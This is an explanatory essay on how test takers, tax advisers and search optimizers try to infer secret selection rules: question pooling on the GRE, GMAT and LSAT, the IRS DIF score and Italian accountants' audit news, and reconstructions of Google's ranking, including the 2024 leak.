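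*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006), an ETS study, examined what happens when thieves take a test to collect its questions. It compared three methods of choosing questions and found that the damage could be very severe, especially if the thieves struck soon after a question pool came into use. Questions stolen in the first week of a ten-week pool are useful for nine more weeks. The most vulnerable method picked the most informative question and used the Sympson–Hetter lottery to limit how often each question appeared. Yi and colleagues followed this with a simulation study in 2008.

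The benefit of using several pools comes from having more questions in total, or from switching pools before people can use what they have learned. If ETS had divided the same 300 questions among three pools and assigned candidates to them at random, each question would still have reached one candidate in ten, so the expected leak would have been the same. Zhang and Chang (2005), in *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, worked out when several pools protect better than one against large-scale sharing if selection is random.

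Lotteries and rotation do not repair a question that has already leaked. *Compromised Item Detection for CAT* (Liu et al., 2019) points out that exposure control is only preventive.

### Websites and recalled questions since 2002

Students carried out the next large pooling effort on the GRE without a company. In the 2001–02 academic year, candidates in East Asia took the computerized test, which ETS offered six days a week, and posted the questions they remembered on Chinese and Korean websites. The Dartmouth's *Cheating scandal rocks GRE, ETS* (2002) reported that average verbal scores rose by 100 points in China and 50 in Korea, on a scale from 200 to 800. Graduate school deans had already complained that some applicants' English was much weaker than their scores implied.

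ETS returned to paper tests in China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and South Korea from October 2002, offering two sittings in the following year and repeating no questions. Chinese students protested. One of them, a Tsinghua University graduate, said in the South China Morning Post's *Students angry at US test changes* that the percentage of cheats was not especially big. That is hard to reconcile with the rise in China's average score. Even if everyone who used the websites had gained 300 points, half the width of the scale, a third of China's candidates would have had to use them to produce that rise. Better teaching or a change in who took the test could have contributed, but ETS checked about 40 countries and, according to CBS News, found a significant rise only in these places.

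Scoretop, a website for people taking the GMAT business school test, sold access to questions pooled from test takers. It charged $30 a month for "VIP access" over five years and had more than 6,000 users, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability* (2008). Sites of this kind encourage subscribers to come back after the test and post what they saw, so the customers also supply the questions. In 2008 the Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the test, won a default judgment of $2.3 million and seized a hard drive with records of the site's members. GMAC cancelled 84 people's scores, according to its *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008). Twelve had posted live questions, and the other 72 had written on the site that they recognized questions in their own test.

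Scoretop may still have been a poor purchase. In *GMAT Cheating*, GMAC's chief psychometrician, Rudner, wrote that the site held very few live questions, that its owner had invented many of the testimonials and that most users gained little or nothing. GMAC had an obvious interest in discouraging customers, but a large question pool would support Rudner's account. In GMAC's *Courts Give Graduate Management Admission Council Domain Name Ownership, Hard Drive*, he had put the test's bank at thousands of questions. But only the questions in use that month matter to a candidate, and FairTest noted that the GMAT reused the same pool for at least several weeks. The 72 confessions prove that some questions got through, but not how many, since most users had no reason to write about it.

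In a recent medical case, it is less clear who pooled the questions. In January 2024 the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) programme announced that it had found anomalous results associated with Nepal (USMLE, 2024). It invalidated the scores of a group of candidates and required them to take another exam. It said that such patterns can indicate prior access to secure questions, but did not identify a source. Several websites were selling recalled questions at about that time. The Hospitalist found one with packages costing up to $799, and a doctor who reviewed a free document from another site thought it contained real but incompletely remembered questions. This does not establish that the Nepali candidates used such a site. Two of them sued for discrimination, and a federal judge dismissed the case in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in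 Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025). The judge found that they had waived their claims and had not stated valid ones anyway, so the ruling did not settle whether they had seen any questions beforehand.

In August 2025 the Law School Admission Council, which owns the LSAT, the American law school admissions test, said it would suspend online testing in mainland China after that October's test. Krinsky, in *Temporarily Suspending Online LSAT Testing in Mainland China*, blamed organized cheating by individuals and companies. They charged up to $8,000, according to JD Journal's *Law Schools on Alert* (2025), and used hidden cameras, remote access to candidates' computers, and questions harvested from earlier tests.

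Harvesting questions is pooling, but answering them for a candidate through a remote connection is not, because the person answering doesn't need to have seen them before. A hidden camera makes pooling more efficient by raising r, the share of questions each person brings back, from perhaps a half to nearly 1. In the 300-question example where all questions are used equally often, eight people with cameras would collect 57% of the pool, compared with 34% for eight people relying on memory.

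LSAC later announced that almost everyone would have to take the test at a centre from August 2026. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal* lists exceptions for some medical needs and for people who live more than 180 miles from a centre. Krinsky explained in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security* that remote candidates were about 40% of all candidates but accounted for most of the scores that LSAC held back for checking. A remote candidate was therefore at least one and a half times as likely as a candidate at a centre to have a score held. A held score is not proof of cheating, and nobody outside LSAC seems to know how common the cheating was. Killoran and Spivey (2025), who advise law school applicants, wrote in *Statement from Dave Killoran of PowerScore and Mike Spivey* that it had probably gone on for several years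 but could have been very small in scale.

### Finding candidates who already know the questions

People usually answer a question faster if they have seen it before. Bungaro and colleagues use this to look for foreknowledge during a test. Their program estimates each candidate's speed and predicts how long each question should take that candidate. For each question, it takes the difference between the logarithms of the actual and predicted times, divides it by the usual spread for that question, and squares the result. It then adds up the squares. For an honest candidate, the total after ten questions should average about 10 and exceed 18.3 only 5% of the time.

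Suppose that a candidate answers two of the ten questions in a quarter of the time that the other eight would predict. With a typical spread of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, the two fast answers raise the total by about 19, which is enough to suggest cheating. The program responds by drawing questions from a more secure set, where foreknowledge is less likely to help, rather than by accusing the candidate. In simulations this made the ability estimates for cheats much more accurate and didn't affect those for honest candidates.

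The method misses a candidate who knows all ten answers and gives every one quickly. The program estimates speed from those same answers, so the candidate looks like a fast worker. Bungaro and colleagues therefore added an early check on speed to catch extreme cases.

Choe and colleagues monitor the questions instead of the people. If a question suddenly becomes easier, it has probably leaked, and the test maker can withdraw it without deciding who cheated. *Detection of Two-Way Outliers in Multivariate Data* (2019) uses a statistical model to search for both leaked questions and candidates who knew them in advance. The paper warns that the model treats any departure from its assumptions as foreknowledge, and recommends that test makers check every flagged case against other evidence.

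That caution is warranted because many flagged candidates may be innocent. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates have seen questions beforehand and the alarm wrongly flags 5% of the others. Even if it catches every cheat, it will also flag about 48 honest candidates, almost half of the total flagged. Moving these candidates to different questions does them far less harm than cancelling their scores.

### Ordinary coaching

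Test-preparation companies mostly teach the subject, explain the format and make students practise, none of which involves secret questions. The measured effect is modest. *The Effect of Admissions Test Preparation* cites a 1999 estimate by Don Powers and Don Rock that commercial coaching adds 13 to 18 points to scores on the maths section of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Each section is scored from 200 to 800, like the GRE sections of 2002. Students' raw gains are larger, but a fair estimate has to allow for differences between students who pay for coaching and those who don't.

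Some tutors report much larger gains. FairTest's *Redux* describes a teacher, also named Kaplan, whose 34 students gained an average of 78 points in maths while a comparison group gained 15, which suggests an effect of 63 points. His course combined 20 hours of classes with at least seven hours of individual tuition. The sample is very small and comes from a single teacher. Even a 63-point gain for each coached student is smaller than the 100-point rise in China's overall average, which included candidates who never looked at the websites.

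Coaching can also uncover a weakness in a type of question. In October 1993 ETS tried out a new kind of pattern question on the GRE, and Ferreira soon found a way to answer it without the reasoning it was meant to test. Kaplan told ETS, which withdrew the whole series. Replacing individual questions would not have helped, because the trick would have worked on new ones too.

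## Tax advisers and secret audit selection

Unlike a test candidate, who can write down questions after the test, a taxpayer never sees any part of the formula that the IRS uses to pick returns for audit. The IRS has described how it makes the formula but keeps secret which entries on a return count and how much.

### How the IRS built the DIF score

Hiniker's *The Selection of Returns for Audit by the IRS* gives an insider's account from the 1980s. Before the IRS had computers for the job, staff looked through returns by hand for signs of error. The first programs applied the same rules of thumb to every return and flagged far more than the IRS could audit. Ranking returns by the number of rules they broke worked better, but it treated every rule as equally important. In 1971 the IRS fully adopted the discriminant function (DIF) score, which gives each sign of error its own weight.

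To find the weights, the IRS needed returns whose correct tax it knew, so every three years examiners audited a random sample in depth. Analysts then compared the returns whose tax changed a lot in the audit with those whose tax changed little or not at all.

They took one entry at a time and split the possible amounts into about ten zones. For each zone, they divided the share of high-change returns that fell in it by the share of the other returns that did. This likelihood ratio is above 1 when an amount is more typical of returns that need an audit. Multiplying the ratio by the entry's weight gives a number of points. Hiniker illustrates this with an invented entry that has a weight of 2:

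| Amount reported | Returns that need an audit | Other returns | Likelihood ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 | 10% | 6% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $101–200 | 25% | 15% | 1.67 | 3.34 |
| $201–225 | 20% | 8% | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| $226–250 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| $251–300 | 20% | 25% | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| $301–375 | 10% | 21% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| $376–450 | 4% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Over $450 | 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.40 |

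The score is the sum of the points for all the entries. The weights account for entries that tend to go wrong together, so the formula doesn't count the same problem twice. Analysts dropped the least useful entries one at a time until another cut would have made the formula worse. That usually left 10 to 15 entries.

Someone who reports $226 instead of $225 here loses three points, someone who reports $201 instead of $200 gains points, and someone who reports $200 instead of $110 loses none. An adviser who assumed the score rose or fell steadily with the amount would misread it.

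An adviser would also have to learn a lot of numbers. The IRS fits a separate formula to each class of taxpayer, and *Resource Requirements and Allocations in IRS' Audit Division* (Hoffman, Joel and Pearl, 1979) lists eight classes of individual returns. Each formula has 10 to 15 entries with about ten zones each, which makes 100 to 150 numbers per formula and 800 to 1,200 for all eight. An adviser whose clients are all small shopkeepers would need only one or two of the formulas.

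Even with the complete tables, a client would not know which score is safe. The IRS ranks the returns and works down from the top until it runs out of staff, so the cut-off depends on its budget and everyone else's returns. Experienced employees also read the high-scoring returns and decide which ones to audit.

A single return's DIF score is a weak guide to how much an audit will change the tax. Hoffman and colleagues ranked returns by score and by the change in tax, then compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Among the high-scoring returns that the IRS would have chosen, the correlation was between 0.13 and 0.43, depending on the class. When they divided each class into 25 groups and compared the group averages, it rose to between 0.83 and 0.96. The IRS can rely on the averages because it selects returns in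 bulk, but an adviser who sees a handful of audits can't work out the scores from their results.

### Aczel's warning ratios

In 1995 Amir Aczel, a statistician at Bentley College in Massachusetts, claimed to have broken the formula anyway. He wrote *How to Beat the IRS at Its Own Game* in response to his own audit, which was intense, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *If IRS Knocks, Audit Is Tougher Than Ever*.

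Aczel's rules concerned deductions as a share of income. The Los Angeles Times' *Tips on How to Keep Off the IRS' Audit List* explained that for small businesses, 52% was a "caution point", and the computer was sure to flag a return above 63%. The two figures were 35% and 44% for itemized personal deductions, and 59% and 67% for farms.

These rules broadly fit Hiniker's account. Points jump from one zone to the next, and Aczel thought that a return past the caution point needed some other oddity before the computer flagged it, as it would if the score were a sum of points. Aczel's exact figures are harder to believe. A single 63% line for all businesses fits poorly with separate formulas for businesses in different income classes, and no ratio can guarantee a flag if the cut-off moves with the IRS's budget.

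Aczel also said that ratios on those three forms triggered roughly 90% of audits. The GAO, Congress's watchdog, later examined 1.1 million audits of returns that the IRS received from 1992 to 1994, and found that the DIF score had selected only 59% of those returns. The IRS may also audit a return because a bank's or employer's figures disagree with it, because the taxpayer has claimed a refund, or because the IRS is already auditing a business partner. Aczel's figure could be right only if many of these other reasons for an audit depended on the same ratios.

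Some tax experts doubted that he had worked out the formula but agreed that small businesses attract many audits. Gary Iskowitz, a former IRS examination chief, told the newspaper that small businesses had the highest rate of noncompliance of any audit category, which an experienced adviser would have known without statistics.

The Los Angeles Times did not report how many returns Aczel had used or how he had derived the ratios. Audited returns alone, however many, cannot show whether businesses above a given ratio are more likely to be audited. That also requires a comparable set of unaudited returns. Suppose that 40% of audited businesses had deductions above 63% of their income. If 40% of all businesses did too, those above the ratio would be no more likely than the rest to be audited. If only 10% of all businesses did, they would be six times as likely.

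Audits were also rare. The Christian Science Monitor's *Two IRS faces* gives a rate of 1.7% of filers for the 1995 fiscal year. An outsider who saw an audit could seldom tell whether the score, another route or a human reviewer had led to the selection, and the IRS had no reason to disclose which.

A reconstruction can also go out of date. GAO reported that the IRS planned to start a new round of random audits in October 1995, which would have supplied data for new formulas. The IRS then shelved the plan, so Aczel's ratios, if they were ever accurate, may have stayed accurate for longer than he could have expected.

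His practical advice did not depend on knowing the secret formula. He told people with large but genuine deductions to keep good records and to attach an explanation of anything unusual, so that the examiner who read the high-scoring returns would see it.

### Selection with machine learning

The legal protection for the formula, described earlier, covers both the selection standards and the data used to set them. The data matter as much as the formula because anyone with the results of the random audits could follow Hiniker's steps and fit a very similar formula.

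The IRS has since added machine learning models, which, according to Mondaq, supplement the DIF score instead of replacing it. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), describes several of them. One replaced a stage of manual screening. It learns how the lines of an individual return normally relate to one another and picks out returns that don't fit. The IRS moved 14 of the former screeners to audits. Another model, which selects individual returns for audit, was still in a pilot phase, and the published report redacts part of its description. A third gives a risk score to each line of a medium-sized company's return and to the return as a whole.

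These models learn from the returns people are currently filing, whereas the DIF formula comes from past audit results. If the IRS retrains them on each year's returns, what counts as unusual will change whenever taxpayers change what they report. A ratio an adviser worked out from this year's audits could then be wrong next year, even if the IRS never decided to update the rule. TIGTA criticized the agency for having no process to check whether the new models select returns better than the old methods.

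An adviser today also has many more rules to discover. PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk* reports that GAO counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS in March 2026, up from 10 in August 2022, though 61% of the 126 were still in development. Not all of these select returns. Don't Mess With Taxes' *AI's potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears* cites a WIRED story in which the IRS described its case selection as more than 100 systems and 700 methods. The agency considered this a problem because it led to duplicated work and poor choices of cases. Having so many methods also makes the rules harder to infer, since two audited clients may have triggered unrelated rules. Money (2026) reports that the IRS has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, and fewer audits would leave advisers with less feedback.

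### What Italian accountants passed on

Much better data on what advisers learn from audits come from Italy, where the tax agency does not disclose its audit rules. Battaglini and colleagues first studied 2.5 million sole proprietors in seven regions. *Tax Professionals and Tax Evasion* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to the whole country, using the returns of 4.7 million taxpayers for fiscal years 2007 to 2013. About 97% of these taxpayers used an accountant, and the average accountant had 31 of them as clients. The records identify the accountant who filed each return, so they show which taxpayers shared one.

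They wanted to know whether a taxpayer reports a different income in the year after an audit of another client of the same accountant. In simplified form, they estimated

log(reported income) = taxpayer's usual level + effect of the year + b × (another client audited last year) + c × (own audit last year) + controls.

The first term compares each taxpayer with themselves in other years, so someone who always underreports can't produce an effect just by having a careless accountant. For small values, b and c are roughly percentage changes in reported income.

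| Estimate | After an audit of another client | After the taxpayer's own audit |
|---|---|---|
| Next year, 2019 version | 1% | 7.7% |
| Next year, 2020 version | 1.5% | 7.5% |
| Three years added up, 2019 version | 9.7% | 16.6% |
| Three years added up, 2020 version | 10% | 16.6% |
| Three years added up, 2020 version with fuller controls | 2% | 11.9% |

The last row differs from the one above it because it also controls for the kinds of return the agency had audited in each of the three years. Battaglini and colleagues write that these controls reduce the estimates slightly, but the controls remove four-fifths of the effect of other clients' audits. The remaining effect is 0.6% in the first and second years and 0.8% in the third, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points, so each year's figure is only just distinguishable from zero. The 9.7% in the first version was probably far too high.

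The average taxpayer reported about €18,600 a year, so a 2% increase is about €370 per client. Across the accountant's 30 other clients, that adds up to roughly €11,200, while the audited client reports about €3,500 more. But the estimate reflects only whether there was at least one other audit, so a second audit at the same practice adds nothing to the €11,200. Across all the audits in the data, the researchers estimate the direct effect at €1.3 billion and the effect on other clients at €0.7 billion.

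### Shared news or like-minded clients

To test for sorting, in which people who want to evade choose tolerant accountants, the researchers followed people who changed accountants, including about 205,000 who had to because theirs had closed. These people showed a clear but weak tendency to move to accountants whose clients evaded about as much as the old accountant's had. For each additional 10 percentage points of income that the new accountant's clients hid, the old accountant's clients had hidden about one point more.

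Sorting can't easily explain why the same taxpayer reports more in the year after someone else's audit. But this could also happen if the tax agency focused on a whole trade or town and frightened everyone in it. The researchers dealt with this partly by leaving out audits by Italy's financial police, who act on local knowledge, and using only those that the tax agency had chosen from its records. After the researchers adjusted for those same records, the trades and provinces of audited and unaudited taxpayers showed no systematic difference in later economic performance.

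They also ran a placebo test, in which they replaced each taxpayer's accountant with a randomly chosen one from the same province and checked whether audits of that accountant's clients had any effect. They did this 1,000 times for each of three kinds of match: accountants with clients in the same trade, those of similar size, and those whose clients had a similar record of evasion. Between 1% and 2.4% of the runs produced a statistically significant effect, which is no more than chance would produce. This is good evidence that sharing an accountant matters and that rival accountants share little information with each other.

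Taxpayers may instead hear about audits directly from one another. The researchers looked at audits of nearby people in the same trade who used other accountants, and found no significant effect. But the estimate was 4.8%, plus or minus about 13 percentage points, so the test could not rule out an effect as large as the one among clients who share an accountant.

The details suggest that accountants pass on specific information. Reported income rose by about 3.5% when the audited client worked in the taxpayer's own trade, compared with 1.3% when none of the audited clients did. A restaurant owner has good reason to take more notice of another restaurant's audit than of a plumber's. Similarity in age and business size also strengthened the response.

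Nobody recorded what the accountants told their clients, though. An accountant who has just been through an audit may become more careful with every return, without mentioning it to anyone. Italian accountants are not liable for their clients' evasion, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

Battaglini and colleagues also found that people were about 6 percentage points less likely to leave their accountant after another of the accountant's clients was audited, and they suggest that clients value the information. But only about 7% of clients change accountants in an average year, so an effect of that size would mean that almost nobody left. That seems too large to be explained by the value of news about audits, and practices with an audited client may keep their clients for other reasons.

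### Why clients reported more

Advisers who pool what they know about audits might be expected to help their clients hide income. The arithmetic certainly favours it. In the model in the 2019 version, a taxpayer who hides an amount e keeps it if undetected and loses T × e if caught. With a probability p of being caught, the average gain is

(1 − p) × e − p × T × e,

which is positive whenever p is below 1/(1 + T). If getting caught costs twice the hidden amount, hiding it pays as long as the risk is below 33%. The agency audited about 1.9% of returns. On financial grounds alone, an accountant who told clients the true rate would be encouraging them to evade, although the model also includes an ethical cost of breaking the law.

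The Italian clients nevertheless reported more, because the news in question was always that an audit had taken place. The model has accountants revise their estimate of the audit rate as a weighted average of what they believed before and what they have seen:

new estimate = (m × old estimate + n × observed rate) ÷ (m + n),

where n is the number of clients and m expresses how firmly the accountant held the old belief, counted in clients. Take an accountant who believes that the rate is 1%, as firmly as if 100 clients had shown it, and who has 31 clients. After a year with one audit, the estimate rises to about 1.5%. After a year with none, it falls to just under 0.8%.

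The same accountant can therefore make clients more careful in one year and less careful in the next. In a typical year, about 47% of Italian accountants had no client audited, and their clients may have become bolder. The study compares years with and without bad news, so it doesn't show whether clients of accountants report more or less overall than they would if everyone had to learn alone.

Another client's audit also did not make a taxpayer's own audit more likely the following year. The clients may have overreacted, or they may have underestimated their risk before the audit and corrected their mistake after it.

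### Weaker and opposite effects elsewhere

American evidence points the same way but is weaker. Battaglini and colleagues summarize a 2018 field experiment by Boning and colleagues on 12,172 firms that the IRS suspected of not handing over income and payroll taxes withheld from employees. Firms received an informational letter, a visit from an IRS officer, or neither. The letters had no effect on other firms that used the same tax preparer. The visits led those other firms to pay more in the next quarter, but the effect disappeared after that. It was also significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten.

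An advantage of the experiment was that researchers chose which firms to visit. But a visit about unpaid payroll tax is less thorough than an audit and may have taught the preparer little about how the IRS selects income tax returns. An effect that lasts only one quarter would also be too brief to influence most annual returns.

Advisers can also pass on ways of paying less tax. In 1991 Klepper, Mazur and Nagin found that American tax preparers discourage clients from breaking clear rules but help them exploit ambiguous ones. Battaglini and colleagues also mention interviews in which tax professionals described how advisers had helped tax shelters spread from client to client. *Joint Audit Engagements and Client Tax Avoidance* (2019) reports that companies in Italy paid lower effective tax rates if their auditors had better connections with other auditors, measured through the clients that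 auditors had served together. In the paper's interpretation, auditors acquire tax expertise through these connections and use it for other clients. Companies that want to pay less tax may also seek out well-connected auditors.

These findings are compatible with the Italian accountants' effect on sole proprietors. Clients can use a clever reading of an ambiguous rule to pay less, whereas they learn from news of an audit that someone may check their returns. Theoretical work by Scotchmer (1989) and by Reinganum and Wilde (1991) treats advisers as a way to reduce the cost and uncertainty of complying with the law. Less uncertainty can lower or raise tax payments. Someone who left out a deduction for fear of a penalty will pay less after learning that it is allowed, while someone who claimed a deduction they wrongly thought was safe will pay more after learning of the mistake.

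### The audit rate and the audit formula

Learning that the agency is auditing restaurants is much easier than learning the formula that picks one restaurant over another. At an audit rate of 1.9%, an Italian accountant with 31 clients sees one audit about every 20 months. That is enough to warn other clients in the same trade, but far too little to estimate a formula with a hundred weights, as the earlier calculation of client-years suggests.

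Battaglini and colleagues were in a far better position to predict audits than any accountant. The agency shared its main risk indicators and helped them choose other relevant variables, though it did not give them its exact algorithm. They also used a statistical program to search 273 variables for the best predictors of audits in a sample of about half a million returns, then tested the predictions on another half a million. Their models scored between about 0.05 and 0.07 on a measure of fit where 0 means giving everyone the same risk and 1 means perfect prediction.

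Low scores are common for rare events. They show how little even a well-informed outsider can tell about who will be audited next, though they don't prove that the researchers missed the rule, since the agency may choose partly by chance among returns that look equally risky. In the 2019 version, a return that passed both of the agency's main checks on whether reported income was plausible was only 12% less likely than average to lead to an audit. With an audit rate near 2%, that lowers the risk by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too little for any ordinary practice to detect from its own clients.

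The Italian averages, however, mostly describe small practices. A national chain with 100,000 clients would see more audits in a year than most of these accountants see in a career. Neither Aczel's ratios nor the Italian study shows how much of a selection formula such a firm has worked out.

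## Search optimizers and consultants who experiment on hidden rules

A search optimizer advises websites on how to rank higher in search engines such as Google. An optimizer can type in a query and see a ranking within a second, while a small tax practice may wait more than a year to see a single audit. The optimizer can also open every page in the ranking and compare the client's with competitors', whereas a tax adviser never sees the returns of other advisers' clients.

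Ten pages can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, so one page of results could provide up to log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 22 bits of information, while a year of one Italian taxpayer's audit outcomes provides about 0.12 bits. The real figure for search is much lower than 22 because an optimizer could have guessed much of the order in advance, but the optimizer can always try another query. Rank-tracking companies can repeat millions of queries on behalf of many websites. They are intermediaries, although anyone could look up most of the feedback they pool.

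Trials are also quick and easy to reverse. A page's owner can rewrite its title in a few minutes and change it back if the page drops in the rankings. Even so, Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, describes much of the work as trial and error and educated guesswork.

### From tracking ranks to changing pages

Search optimizers start with rank tracking, in which a program submits the same queries every day and records where each page appears. They then measure features of those pages, such as their length or the words in their titles, and check which features correlate with a high rank.

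Optimizers usually measure how a feature relates to rank with a correlation. Zyppy's *Unimportant Google Ranking Factors for SEO* reports that in 2015 the software company Moz found a correlation of 0.04 between rank and the length of a site's domain registration. Squaring 0.04 gives 0.0016, so the feature would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in rank. A high correlation would not prove much either, because careful site owners tend to do many things well at once and Google may reward only one of them.

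A controlled edit can separate the two explanations. Suppose that a shop has 100 similar product pages, and that each page's rank drifts by about five places a month for unrelated reasons. The optimizer rewrites the titles of 50 pages chosen at random and leaves the other 50 alone. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

5 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 1 place,

so a gain of three places would stand out clearly. A shop with only four pages would have a standard error of five places and could not tell the same gain from chance. An optimizer who serves 25 such shops can run the test on all of them and combine the results.

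When Google changes its formula, many sites' rankings change at once, so optimizers can also compare the sites that dropped with those that didn't. Suppose 40 of an optimizer's 200 client sites drop after an update. Of those 40, 30 (75%) contain text copied from elsewhere, compared with 32 (20%) of the other 160, so copied text is a plausible cause. But Google may have changed several things at once, and sites with copied text may have other faults in common. The optimizer can learn more by removing the copied text from some of the sites and not from others.

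Experiments can still be slow. *How to Improve Your Search Engine Ranking* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2014) describes two that failed. The researchers first copied two well-known websites to a new domain, to keep the text the same while changing the site's reputation. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index, took in very few of the copies. They then built artificial sites with keywords in different places, planning to edit each page once Google had ranked it. The crawler came about once a week and indexed fewer than 20 pages per domain, so several weeks of measurements produced too little data to analyse. An edit produces no feedback until the crawler returns, and optimizers whose clients have established sites probably wait less for it than a researcher with a new domain.

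### A reconstruction of Google's ranking

Su and colleagues then gave up on isolating single criteria and tried to reproduce the whole ranking from existing pages. Their result, first presented in 2010, is now out of date. It depends on PageRank, which scores a page's importance based on the links that lead to it, and Google no longer publishes those scores.

They collected the top 100 results for each of 60 one-word queries, such as "boron" and "adagio", and recorded 17 features of every page, though Google said it used more than 200. They fitted their model to 15 of the queries and tested it on the other 45.

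The model was a weighted sum, like the IRS's score in its simplest form. A computer searched for the weights that gave the smallest total penalty for departing from Google's order. Each pair of pages in the wrong order added to the penalty, and it added more if the two were far apart in Google's ranking or near the top of it. A hundred results contain 4,950 pairs, so even 15 queries provide plenty of comparisons, though many of them overlap.

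One set of weights did not suit the whole list, so the researchers fitted three. They fitted the first to all 100 pages, kept the 50 with the highest scores and fitted the second to those. They then fitted the third to the best 25 and used it to choose the final ten. The weighted sum got eight of Google's top ten right for 54% of queries with the extra rounds, compared with 18% without them.

| Search engine and pages | Correct predictions | Share of queries |
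|---|---|---|
| Google, all pages | At least 7 of the top 10 | 78% |
| Google, pages less than a day old | At least 9 of the top 10 | 77% |
| Bing, all pages | More than 5 of the top 10 | 44% |

Someone picking ten of the 100 pages at random would get one right on average. The pages less than a day old were easier to predict because they were all about the same age and did not yet have PageRank scores, so fewer criteria could affect their order.

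Bing was harder, and Su and colleagues thought this was because it used machine learning to rank pages. They tried a neural network, which is more flexible than the weighted sum, and it matched Bing's order better on the queries used to fit it but worse on new ones. It had fitted accidental patterns in a small set of training queries, as flexible models often do when they have too little data.

In the Google model, PageRank had the largest weight, followed by the keyword's appearance in the site's name, the page title, the short description that authors write for search engines, and the rest of the web address. Optimizers had not agreed on anything like this ranking. In a 2007 survey of 37 experts, seven of the top ten criteria concerned links, compared with three in a poll of internet users and one in a marketing expert's list. None of the three lists included the description. Years of client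 feedback had not produced a shared and accurate picture of the rule, perhaps because nobody had pooled it systematically.

The model could also be used to test rumours. Some optimizers believed that Google marked pages down for errors in their code. About a fifth of the pages had such errors, and adding them to the model made almost no difference. Another rumour was that Google ranked blogs lower, and the predictions did improve when the model included a penalty for blogs. Without the penalty, the model would have ranked one blog post 8th, but Google ranked it 32nd.

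That does not prove that Google had a rule against blogs. Searchers may have clicked on blogs less, and Su and colleagues could not measure clicks. Because they suspected that Google used clicks, they picked queries that would draw few of them. Their model could therefore predict most of the top ten for obscure queries without including clicks, which may have mattered a great deal for popular queries.

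Later researchers automated the edits too. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (2020) presents a program that replaces passages in a page to raise its rank for a given query. The program has no access to the ranking function, only to past rankings for the query. Its training rewards replacements that improve the rank while keeping the text coherent.

### The 2024 leak as a test of inference

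Google representatives said repeatedly that clicks did not affect rankings. Rand Fishkin, a co-founder of Moz, ran several experiments on the question between 2013 and 2015 and came to believe that they did. In October 2023 Pandu Nayak, a Google vice-president, testified in the US government's antitrust case about a system called Navboost. He said it dated from around 2005 and agreed that it was one of the signals that helped rank search results.

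A leak followed within months. According to Fishkin's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (SparkToro, 2024), someone at Google seems to have accidentally published internal documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2024, and it stayed there until May. Erfan Azimi, who ran a search optimization business, brought it to Fishkin. Its more than 2,500 pages listed 14,014 attributes, pieces of data that Google's software can store or look up. Two former Google employees told Fishkin that the documentation looked genuine.

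Some optimizers were sceptical. Search Engine Journal reported early on that the material resembled public documentation for another Google product. According to ProMarket, Google then confirmed that the leak was authentic but said that some documents might be outdated or incomplete. ProMarket compared the attributes to ingredients without the recipe.

| What optimizers or Azimi believed | Evidence from the leak or testimony | How well supported |
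|---|---|---|
| Clicks affect rankings | Navboost testimony; attributes for good clicks, bad clicks and the last longest click | Strongly |
| Google rates whole sites as well as single pages | An attribute called "siteAuthority" | The score exists, but its effect is unknown |
| Google ranks pages using data from its Chrome browser | Attributes for Chrome visits to pages and sites | Partly: one document suggests a use in choosing the extra links shown under a result |
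| Human raters' scores affect live rankings | Stored ratings, one set of which is normally filled in only for evaluation | Unclear |
| Google favours chosen sites on sensitive subjects | Labels for authorities on Covid and elections | The labels exist, but how Google uses them is unknown |
| Google built Chrome mainly to collect click data | Azimi's account | Not supported by the documentation |

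Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, collected the first reactions, which focused on siteAuthority, Navboost and features that Google had denied using. The matches between the leak and optimizers' beliefs are less impressive than they look, because a list of 14,014 attributes is likely to contain something that resembles almost any guess, and optimizers had made many. A fair test would have used a complete list of their beliefs, written before the leak, and counted the wrong ones too. The belief about clicks holds up best because it was specific, Google had denied it, and the testimony supports it independently.

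The leak also did not include any weights. A client should work on attracting clicks if clicks have a weight of 0.9 and links a weight of 0.1, but on getting links if the weights are reversed, and the leaked list of attributes is consistent with both. A weight can also be zero, since Google may have retired an attribute, kept it for testing or never used it. Fishkin pointed out that the documentation marks some attributes as obsolete, which suggests that the others were still in use, but he urged readers not to treat any single attribute as proof of what Google uses to rank pages.

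The documentation also distinguishes "squashed" from "unsquashed" clicks, and Google appears to be able to filter out clicks it does not want to count. Anyone trying to benefit from fake clicks would therefore have to discover the filter as well as know that clicks count. On this evidence, outsiders were testing the right idea about eight years after Navboost began and about ten years before Google acknowledged it in court, but nobody outside Google seems to have worked out the formula.

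### A patent for misleading experimenters

In 2005 Google applied for a patent on a way to confuse people who edit pages and watch what happens. The patent office approved it in 2012 and an updated version in 2014, according to Search Engine Journal.

Normally, when a page or the links to it change, the page moves to its new position as soon as Google recalculates the ranking. Under the patented method, Google calculates the new position but does not move the page there directly. If extra links should raise a page's score from 0.60 to 0.66, one version raises the score gradually over about 70 days. Another lowers it for about 20 days in the patent's example, then lets it rise to 0.66.

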